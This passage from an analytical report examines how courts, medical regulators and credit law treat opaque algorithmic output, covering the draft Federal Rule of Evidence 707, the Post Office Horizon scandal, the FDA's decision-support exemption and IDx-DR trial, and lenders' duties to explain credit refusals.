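Under the redraft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually decide that the party offering the result has not shown that the method is reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving with strong evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low.

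The note also makes the validation route harder to abuse. Judges should ask whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether the tests resembled the case at hand. They should also ask whether anyone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. The New York DNA program would have done badly on independent access, because outside experts could not examine its code for years.

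Even without the exemption, a simple system would be easier to defend in court than a complex one. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would include a computer running the four-line rule list for predicting rearrest. But an expert could explain that list to a judge in a few minutes, while the owner of a large neural network would need studies, records and outside evaluators. A police force that expects to use a system's output in court therefore has a reason to choose one it can explain, unless a complex system performs much better and has been well validated.

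### Whether the rule is needed, and whether it lets in too much

The Department of Justice opposes the draft Rule 707. Its representative told the committee in May 2026 that parties were not yet offering AI output in court without an expert, and that judges could already require one. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence.

Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, used the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones, to show when machine output should require an expert. An exact copy of someone's messages may need no expert. But software that searches those messages for patterns and infers who matters most in a drug ring is doing an analyst's job. Roth said that under the present rules a judge could admit that inference through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 check.

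The defender's distinction is sound, and it addresses some of the worry about breadth. It depends on what the software does in the case, not on how advanced the product is. The same program can copy a phone for one trial and draw conclusions about people for the next. A deployer can therefore narrow the task by giving the court the copied messages and leaving the inference to a detective who can answer questions about it.

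Other critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a business-oriented legal group, feared that the rule would let in more unreliable AI evidence. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports the aim of keeping such evidence from juries but argues that the rule's wording, by setting conditions for AI evidence without an expert, might suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. The committee's note denies any such purpose and says the standards will ordinarily be impossible to meet unless an expert appears.

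One written submission in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected to borrowing Rule 702 at all, because the rule's wording suits human experts, not models. Separate standards for machines could be more precise, but the same software would then be subject to one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did, and a party could choose whichever was easier.

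Even with a good test for admission, the jury may have nobody to question, because the redraft lets an expert satisfy the judge before trial, possibly in writing, and never appear before the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, asked the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial in this situation. The other side could still call its own expert or show that the program had given inconsistent answers, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right.

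The committee had considered a stricter version that required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred the more flexible version, partly because future systems might be so well validated that an expert would add little. That is reasonable in a dispute over the distance between two towns, but the stricter version would much better protect a criminal defendant who may not have the money to hire their own expert.

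### Hearsay as an alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the law should widen the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, rather than start with the rules for experts. His article is due to appear in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract. He agrees that existing rules work when an expert relies on AI, but says no rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out.

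Under Rule 707, the judge asks whether the output is reliable, which may require a hearing with experts. Bellin's plan would instead exclude the officer's testimony about ChatGPT unless it fell within an exception. That would take less work in the easy cases, and trial judges apply the hearsay rule every day.

The committee had assumed that hearsay law would not help, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with software. Bellin answers that hearsay law also has well-developed exceptions for sorting statements that courts should hear from those they should not.

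Some of those exceptions would transfer easily to software. Courts admit routine business records because companies depend on their accuracy, and the output of a system that a bank uses every day might qualify for a similar reason. Other exceptions make no sense for software, such as the one for remarks made in shock, before the speaker has time to lie. If a new system fit no category, the judge would probably fall back on the general exception for statements with enough guarantees of trustworthiness. The judge would then have to consider error rates and explanations, so these harder cases would raise much the same questions as under Rule 707.

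### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its redraft for another round of comment. Members wanted to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers first, and planned a symposium for their autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October 2026 in Boston. They intended to discuss Rule 707 alongside a draft rule on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had faced a deepfake challenge. The day after the scheduled meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described judges as still considering changes to the rules.

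Neither draft is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the difficulty of defining AI and the slow pace of rule-making. For now, federal judges have to decide case by case how to handle AI output offered without an expert witness.

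### The Post Office computer

The British Post Office scandal involved an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office used in its branches from 1999. Horizon did not use AI or make predictions. When it showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office often accused the person running the branch of theft or false accounting. It brought many of the prosecutions itself, and about 700 people were convicted in them.

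English law made this easier. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant challenging Horizon therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

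In 2015 a branch worker in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The bookkeeping is simple, but a branch manager would see only the missing £24,000, not its cause. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

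Rule 707 would probably not have helped the Horizon defendants, because a cash balance is a business record, not the sort of conclusion an expert gives. Horizon's calculations were simple in principle, so a more explainable kind of system would not have helped much either. The defendants needed the logs and a rule requiring the Post Office to show that the figures were sound.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, and reform remains under review. The ministry suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and leaving out things like text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It faces the same difficulty the American committee had with simple instruments. Courts can't hold a hearing about every digital record, but before the scandal most judges would have said that a till and its accounts needed no proof.

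## Medical software: advice a doctor can check and a device that diagnoses alone

Courts often examine software only after it has harmed someone, but medical regulators can demand evidence before anyone uses it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of a new device often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress has exempted some software whose advice a doctor can check. The FDA has authorised software that diagnoses an eye disease without any doctor looking at the pictures of the eye.

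### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers decision-support software, which gives health professionals information or advice about a patient. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
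3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when they decide what to do for a patient.

The fourth criterion gives developers a commercial reason to make their software checkable. Suppose two companies sell programs that suggest treatments for the same disease, using the same medical records. One program shows the doctor which facts it used and which guideline it applied, while the other shows only a ranked list of drugs. If both meet the other three criteria, the first company can sell its program without going to the FDA. The second has to comply with the rules for devices or change its program to explain its recommendations.

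Developers can also stay exempt from device regulation by leaving out features that would trigger it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, includes the example of a program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment from their diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program as a device, but it would if the program also analysed brain scans. A developer whose program would work better with the scans may therefore drop them, leaving hospitals with a less capable system. The program can still use a radiologist's written report, so a person interprets the scan instead of the software.

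A simple program can still be a device. One of the FDA's examples applies a scoring rule to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. A doctor might be able to add up the score by hand, but would have little time to question it. Another example is a program that looks for an irregular rhythm in five consecutive gaps between heartbeats, which counts as analysing a pattern however simple the rule is. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

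### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a version with minor corrections on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency intends to apply the law.

The biggest change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. In 2022 the FDA wanted a list of options, partly because the Act uses the plural "recommendations". The law firm Covington points out that this seemed to force developers to offer alternatives even when only one treatment made sense.

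This is narrower than it sounds, because the agency has not changed its reading of the law and could still decide to regulate such a program. It also hasn't explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests that the FDA still expects a list but accepts that some lists have only one item. This reading seems sensible, since adding poor treatments to the list would not help a doctor judge the good one.

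The FDA's rule on urgent decisions has changed little. The 2022 guidance kept programs for time-critical decisions under regulation because of the third criterion. The new version does so mainly because of the fourth, since a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA has not said where between those two cases a decision becomes time-critical.

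The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor might prescribe a drug because the program suggested it, despite an allergy recorded in the notes, or miss a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. The agency believes these mistakes are more likely when people have to act quickly.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for supporting this with a single 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. That is thin evidence for a rule that affects so much medical software. Urgency may also be only part of the problem. A doctor with 15 minutes for an appointment has time to read an explanation but may still skip it, and the exemption does not depend on whether doctors read it.

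To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the program is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which information it needs, how to obtain it and why it matters
- how the developers built and tested the program, in plain language, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

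The 2026 version puts more emphasis on making this information easy to use. Developers should show the most important parts first and keep further detail available, so that the doctor doesn't have to search through pages of statistics.

### Kidney failure on one side, mammograms on the other

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software suggests treatments for kidney failure. The program reads the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details from the medical record, then lists the options that clinical guidelines support. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and reports whether any expected information was missing. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the training to understand the guidelines.

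Suppose the program lists a form of dialysis that works through the abdomen. The doctor can look up the guideline and see which of the patient's details matched it. She may know about an old abdominal operation that isn't in the record and would make this treatment risky. She would then have good grounds to reject the suggestion, even though the program made no mistake with the data it had.

An example on the other side of the line suggests follow-up after a mammogram. This program also reads the medical record, including the radiologist's report, and lists options for the doctor. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and compared its performance with later cancer diagnoses. They clearly state its purpose and the patients it is for, and the decision is again not urgent. The FDA still treats it as a device, for three reasons:

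- The doctor does not know exactly which information the program takes from the record and the report.
- The developers do not give enough detail about their data, such as whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or how breast density and ethnicity varied among the patients.
- The doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

If the program suggests an extra ultrasound, the doctor can't tell whether it is responding to dense breast tissue, a sister's cancer or a typing error in the record. Even excellent validation results would not help her check this recommendation. The developers can still apply to the FDA to sell the program as a device, or disclose what is missing and try to qualify for the exemption.

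### Could a black box qualify?

Much of what the mammogram program lacks is documentation. Its developers could list its inputs and describe their data without changing the model. The FDA asks for plain-language background even if the software is complex or proprietary, and accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general method. A company could therefore clearly describe a neural network that nobody can follow and argue that it meets the fourth criterion. Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address AI or proprietary algorithms, so it is uncertain whether this argument would succeed.

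The harder requirement is showing what influenced the recommendation for a particular patient. A developer could use a tool such as LIME, which approximates how a black-box model behaves on cases similar to the patient's. This is more useful if the doctor can see whether each variable raised or lowered the estimate. Suppose a neural network repeats the pneumonia project's mistake and estimates a low risk of death for a patient with asthma. If the screen lists "age, asthma, blood pressure" as the key variables, the doctor may assume that asthma raised the estimate. If it shows that asthma lowered the estimate, she has a good chance of noticing the mistake. But the approximation could also leave asthma out, and she would have no way of knowing. In an additive model, by contrast, the asthma term on the screen is part of the calculation itself.

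The FDA also says it is helpful for doctors to understand how the program applied its logic to the patient. Its examples include matching the patient to the criteria in a guideline and comparing the patient with a reference database. It is hard to see what equivalent a large neural network could offer. However, these are recommendations, and developers may use other methods that achieve the same purpose.

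The objection is partly right. A doctor can review advice without following every calculation if the advice rests on a source outside the software, such as a published guideline she can read. When a model has found its own pattern in 100,000 records, she has no such source to consult, and a description of how the developers trained it is a poor substitute. This may be why the FDA repeatedly stresses "well-understood and accepted sources". That emphasis protects the doctor's ability to check the advice, but it also makes it harder to exempt programs that have found something new.

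A more serious weakness is that the exemption depends on what the software is intended to do. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to test in some cases whether users can understand the information. Because exempt software is not a device, the agency does not review its validation results before it goes on sale. If doctors accept the advice without checking it, patients are protected by neither the doctor's independent judgement nor the FDA's review.

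### IDx-DR: a diagnosis with no doctor reading the images

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose some or all of their sight to this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, each year. Treatment works best when doctors find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

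The company IDx built a system to test people at the clinics where they already go for their diabetes. In April 2018 the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. The software then gives either a referral to an eye care professional or an instruction to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs are too poor, the software prompts staff to take new ones.

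IDx-DR could not qualify for the Cures Act exemption, because it analyses images and no professional reviews its reasoning. But its internal design follows the way eye doctors work. Separate detectors look for typical signs of the disease, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers trained each detector on one kind of damage, using more than a million small image patches in total. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a diagnosis.

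This makes the system easier to assess than a single network that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis. For example, the developers can test the bleeding detector separately and improve it without replacing the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues also expected less racial bias, because the signs of the disease are the same in every ethnic group. However, most of the detectors are neural networks that people can't interpret, and IDx has not published the source code. A patient who is referred can't tell from the result which sign the software found.

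The FDA authorised the software only for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The software looks only for retinopathy that is worse than mild, including swelling at the centre of the retina. Its labelling warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, another disease that can cause blindness.

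These limits mean that the software can fail to refer people with signs of eye disease. Of the 819 people whose results the trial could fully analyse, 11 had a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. It also did not refer 13 of the 26 people who had signs associated with ageing of the retina. A specialist examining their eyes could have noticed these signs, but many of these patients might not have seen a specialist at all.

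### How the trial tested it

IDx paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had symptoms or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and got four hours of training, as staff at an ordinary clinic might. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and detailed scans of the same patients. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing what IDx-DR had found.

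An outside firm locked the system before the trial and held the results, so IDx could not adjust the algorithm or see the results during the trial. The researchers could fully compare the two diagnoses for 819 people.

| Result from IDx-DR | Reading centre found more than mild disease | Reading centre found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

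The researchers had set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system refers) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

IDx-DR's true sensitivity could be below the 85% target, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The specialist centre also had no complete grading for 40 people. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, and it would still have passed the test.

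Even so, this test was much closer to everyday use than the pneumonia network's AUC, because it measured how well the system works when a clinic's own staff take the photographs. A nearly identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, which could not show this. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to photographs taken by beginners, and partly to a stricter comparison that used images showing more of the retina.

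The usefulness of a result also depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, where the researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar, 73% of referrals were correct. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly refer about 87 people and wrongly refer about 84, so about half of its referrals would be correct.

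*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity also varied, from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases, measured against a similar expert standard.

### Who answers for a wrong result

A doctor who uses an exempt program makes the decision and is responsible for it. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". Without it, a family doctor who could not interpret a retinal photograph would be responsible for a diagnosis she could not check.

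The company can probably afford this promise because the device's task is narrow. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device would miss about 26 of them at the sensitivity measured in the trial. A company can estimate how many of those patients will come to harm before their next test and set its prices accordingly. That estimate would be much harder to make for a program that answers any medical question.

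Liability helps only patients who discover the mistake. Someone who is wrongly referred soon finds out, because a specialist examines her eyes and corrects the result without needing to know how the software reached it. But a patient who is wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to complain. The FDA accepted this risk partly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test offers another chance to detect it. If misses were independent, the system would miss the disease in the same person twice in a row less than 2% of the time. But if it misses a subtle sign once, it may be likely to miss it again.

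Alex London's argument for putting accuracy first is persuasive here, because specialists can establish who has the disease without acting on the software's answer. The trial, the referral and the repeat test protect the patient, and explaining the neural networks would add little protection.

### Locked devices and changes approved in advance

A trial shows how well one version of a system works. A locked device does not change, so its trial remains relevant as long as the patients and cameras stay similar. An adaptive device changes as it learns from new cases. The FDA's regulation for retinal diagnostic software refers to an "adaptive algorithm", although IDx-DR was locked for its trial.

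Locking the algorithm doesn't guarantee the same result for the same patient, since two photographs of an eye are never identical. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each. IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same result every time it could read the images. For the other person, one of the ten results differed from the rest.

A system that kept learning in clinics might improve, but it would get little feedback on the cases it missed. Specialists would examine the patients it referred and identify false alarms, but they would not see many of the patients it cleared. Each update to the system would also make the original trial a less reliable guide to how the current version performs.

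A locked device repeats its mistakes until the maker changes it, and a significant change can require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one.

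The company behind IDx-DR used an early version of this idea in 2018, when it gave the FDA a protocol that specified how large a software change would have to be before requiring the agency's permission.

A more recent example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its makers retrained it under an approved plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The makers tested it on patients whose data had not been used for training, and checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. Both versions were locked, so the device did not learn by itself while doctors were using it.

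Such a plan controls average performance better than it controls individual results. Suppose the old and new versions each detect a disease in 174 of 200 test patients who have it, and so meet the same target. The new version may still miss ten patients whom the old one caught and catch ten whom the old one missed. Someone who wants to challenge a result therefore needs to know which version produced it, and the maker needs to keep that version.

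In 2022, Congress added change control plans to the law on medical devices, for every kind of device. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. Plans remain voluntary, an FDA official said at a conference covered in RAPS's *Experts*. In the latest full count, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

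### When to rely on a doctor and when to rely on a test

The kidney program is limited to advising a doctor, who can check its advice and makes the decision. IDx-DR diagnoses on its own, but it is restricted to a limited range and does not learn continuously, so that one trial can cover nearly everything it does.

The kidney program would be difficult to test the way IDx tested its system. Two patients with the same blood results may reasonably choose different treatments because one lives alone or wants to keep working. No reading centre could grade those choices as right or wrong, and the doctor and patient know things that are not in the medical record.

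Experts have an agreed standard for diagnosing retinopathy, and a family doctor usually has little to add. If she can't judge the photographs, she will either accept the software's diagnosis or overrule it for poor reasons, even if she is shown the suspected signs. Asking her to approve each diagnosis would then only make the process look more accountable. Leaving the decision with a person protects patients only if that person has the knowledge and time to disagree.

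Generative AI, which can write answers to almost any question, is hard to fit into either approach. Hardian Health gives the example of OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions. A doctor can type in anything about a patient and may get a single, specific diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the service counts as a device. Nobody can list its inputs in advance, as the FDA recommends, and no single trial could cover all its possible uses.

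A hospital could still use such a model for a narrower job. The FDA's 2026 guidance includes software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if the radiologist revises and approves the draft and the software never analyses the image. The radiologist has already looked at the scan, so she is well placed to notice errors in the summary.

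The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate broader uses. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and has received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that general approach but asks the agency to refine it.

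## Credit decisions: the duty to give reasons and the case for complex models

A software company can stay outside FDA regulation by showing doctors the basis for its advice, but lenders in the United States must explain credit refusals whatever system they use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required them to give applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. This is easier with a points score than with a complex model, which seems to favor requiring simple models. However, some economists and computer scientists have argued that such a requirement would make lending less accurate and could make it less fair.

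### Reasons from a points score

A credit scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a bank uses four factors and a pass mark of 200. An applicant scores 160, so the bank refuses her. (The numbers are invented.)

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50 | 62 | 80 |
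| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 55 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 45 | 42 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 228 |

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score (see the extract in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*). It must give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, describes two acceptable ways to choose those reasons in its *Comment for 1002.9*.

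The bank can compare her with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. She is 25 points behind them on her use of credit limits and 12 behind on missed payments, so those are the main reasons it would give her. If the bank instead compares her with all applicants, she is 30 points behind on missed payments and 28 behind on use of credit limits, so missed payments come first. Two banks with the same scorecard could therefore put different reasons first, and both would comply.

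The letter can be short. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But the reasons must be the real ones, even if they seem odd, so a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car has to say so.

The applicant therefore learns which parts of her file to check, and can look for a missed payment that belongs to someone else. She can't learn from the letter whether correcting such an error would gain her the 40 points she needs, although the bank could work that out from the scorecard in a minute.

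### Why a complex model makes this harder

The comparison works because the points for one factor don't depend on the others. The applicant scored 42 points lower than people who narrowly passed. That gap is exactly the sum of her shortfalls on individual factors, minus the three points by which she beat them on time at her address.

Complex models often gain accuracy by letting factors interact. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 5% for an applicant with a long credit history and low borrowing, 6% for one with a short history or high borrowing but not both, and 20% for one with both. The bank refuses anyone above 10%. For an applicant with both, removing either factor would cut the risk by 14 points. Attributing 14 points to each factor gives a total of 28, but the applicant's risk is only 15 points above the 5% baseline. If the bank instead starts with the 5% applicant and adds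 high borrowing, the risk rises by just one point.

SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, handles this by averaging each factor's effect over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Here it would assign 7.5 points to each, which add up to the correct total. But she still couldn't learn from a letter listing "high borrowing" and "short credit history" that neither would have mattered much without the other.

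Models can have hundreds of inputs, and many of them measure nearly the same thing. If a tool divides the effect of high borrowing among ten similar measures of debt, each may look minor, and the letter may list a less important reason instead. A lender can reduce this problem by grouping related inputs before ranking them. An additive model like the one for pneumonia patients avoids the problem of interacting factors, except in its pair terms.

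### The American duty after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons, and that a model's complexity or opacity did not excuse them from doing so. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason from a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

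The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists them. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), the bureau wanted to reduce compliance burdens and noted that guidance is generally non-binding.

Withdrawing the circulars removed no duty if they had created none. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, with no exception for complex models. A lender that can't tell which factors led to a refusal still can't comply. But it is now less likely to be caught, because the CFPB has also cut back its enforcement.

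### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it less clear who owes the applicant an explanation. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Such a decision generally needs the person's consent, a contract that makes it necessary, or a law that authorises it.

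The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), applied this article to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision about the applicant because any harm came from the bank's independent choice, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*.

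The court disagreed and held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Without this ruling, applicants could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could have said that explaining refusals was the bank's job. The test also depends on how lenders behave, which is harder to misrepresent than the score's stated role as one factor among several. It leaves open how much influence the score must have to meet the "strongly" requirement. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, while one whose staff regularly approve such people probably doesn't. A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to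 limit how far the score determines its decisions and give its staff real discretion.

### What counts as an explanation

In the next case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that judgment, asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her.

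According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Just sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

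A simple model therefore does not replace an explanation. Most phone customers would learn nothing from a formula with 20 weights, even though a statistician might call it perfectly transparent. The company could use a complex model, as long as it can describe in plain terms what the model did with the customer's data.

The court wanted explanations to help people challenge decisions, for example by revealing that the company had used someone else's debt. Telling an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result mostly offers recourse, meaning a way to get a better result in future. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to the stronger kinds of evidence, such as the data a company holds about them.

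Dun & Bradstreet does not have to publish its formula. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that national laws cannot, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Eric Loomis had no similar procedure for challenging his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

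### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers partly automated decisions. If a deployer uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

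The start date for the right in Article 86 is uncertain. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems on that list, including those for credit assessment, the postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amended text of *Article 113* applies the delay to the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading people have had the right since August 2026.

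However, the delayed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply to any system. The plain reading seems better, because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name, but a cautious applicant would rely on the GDPR for now.

### Supervising a complex model

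None of these laws requires a simple model, and *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) gives lawmakers a reason to hesitate before requiring one. It analyses a regulator that oversees a lender's credit model. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or fewer losses in a recession. The model is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables.

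The regulator can require a simple model that uses only those few variables, which gives it complete control, or it can allow a complex model and dictate only the weights in the summary. In the second case, the lender will follow the regulator on everything the summary covers and decide the rest itself.

Let L be the lender's preferred prediction for each applicant, R the regulator's, and x the variables in the summary. If both options use the same variables, the regulator does better with the complex model exactly when

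min over β of E[(L − R − β·x)²] < min over β of E[(R − β·x)²]

Requiring a simple model is worth it only if the part of the disagreement between the regulator and the lender that the summary misses is larger than the part of the regulator's own ideal model that a simple model can't reproduce.

One of the paper's examples involves home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. Suppose the summary covers only past defaults. The lender thinks having a credit line raises the chance of repayment by four percentage points, and the regulator thinks it raises it by three. (The numbers are invented.) If the regulator allows the complex model, the model overstates the credit line's effect by one point, by the regulator's estimate. If the regulator requires a simple model based on past defaults, the model ignores the credit line and is off by three points.

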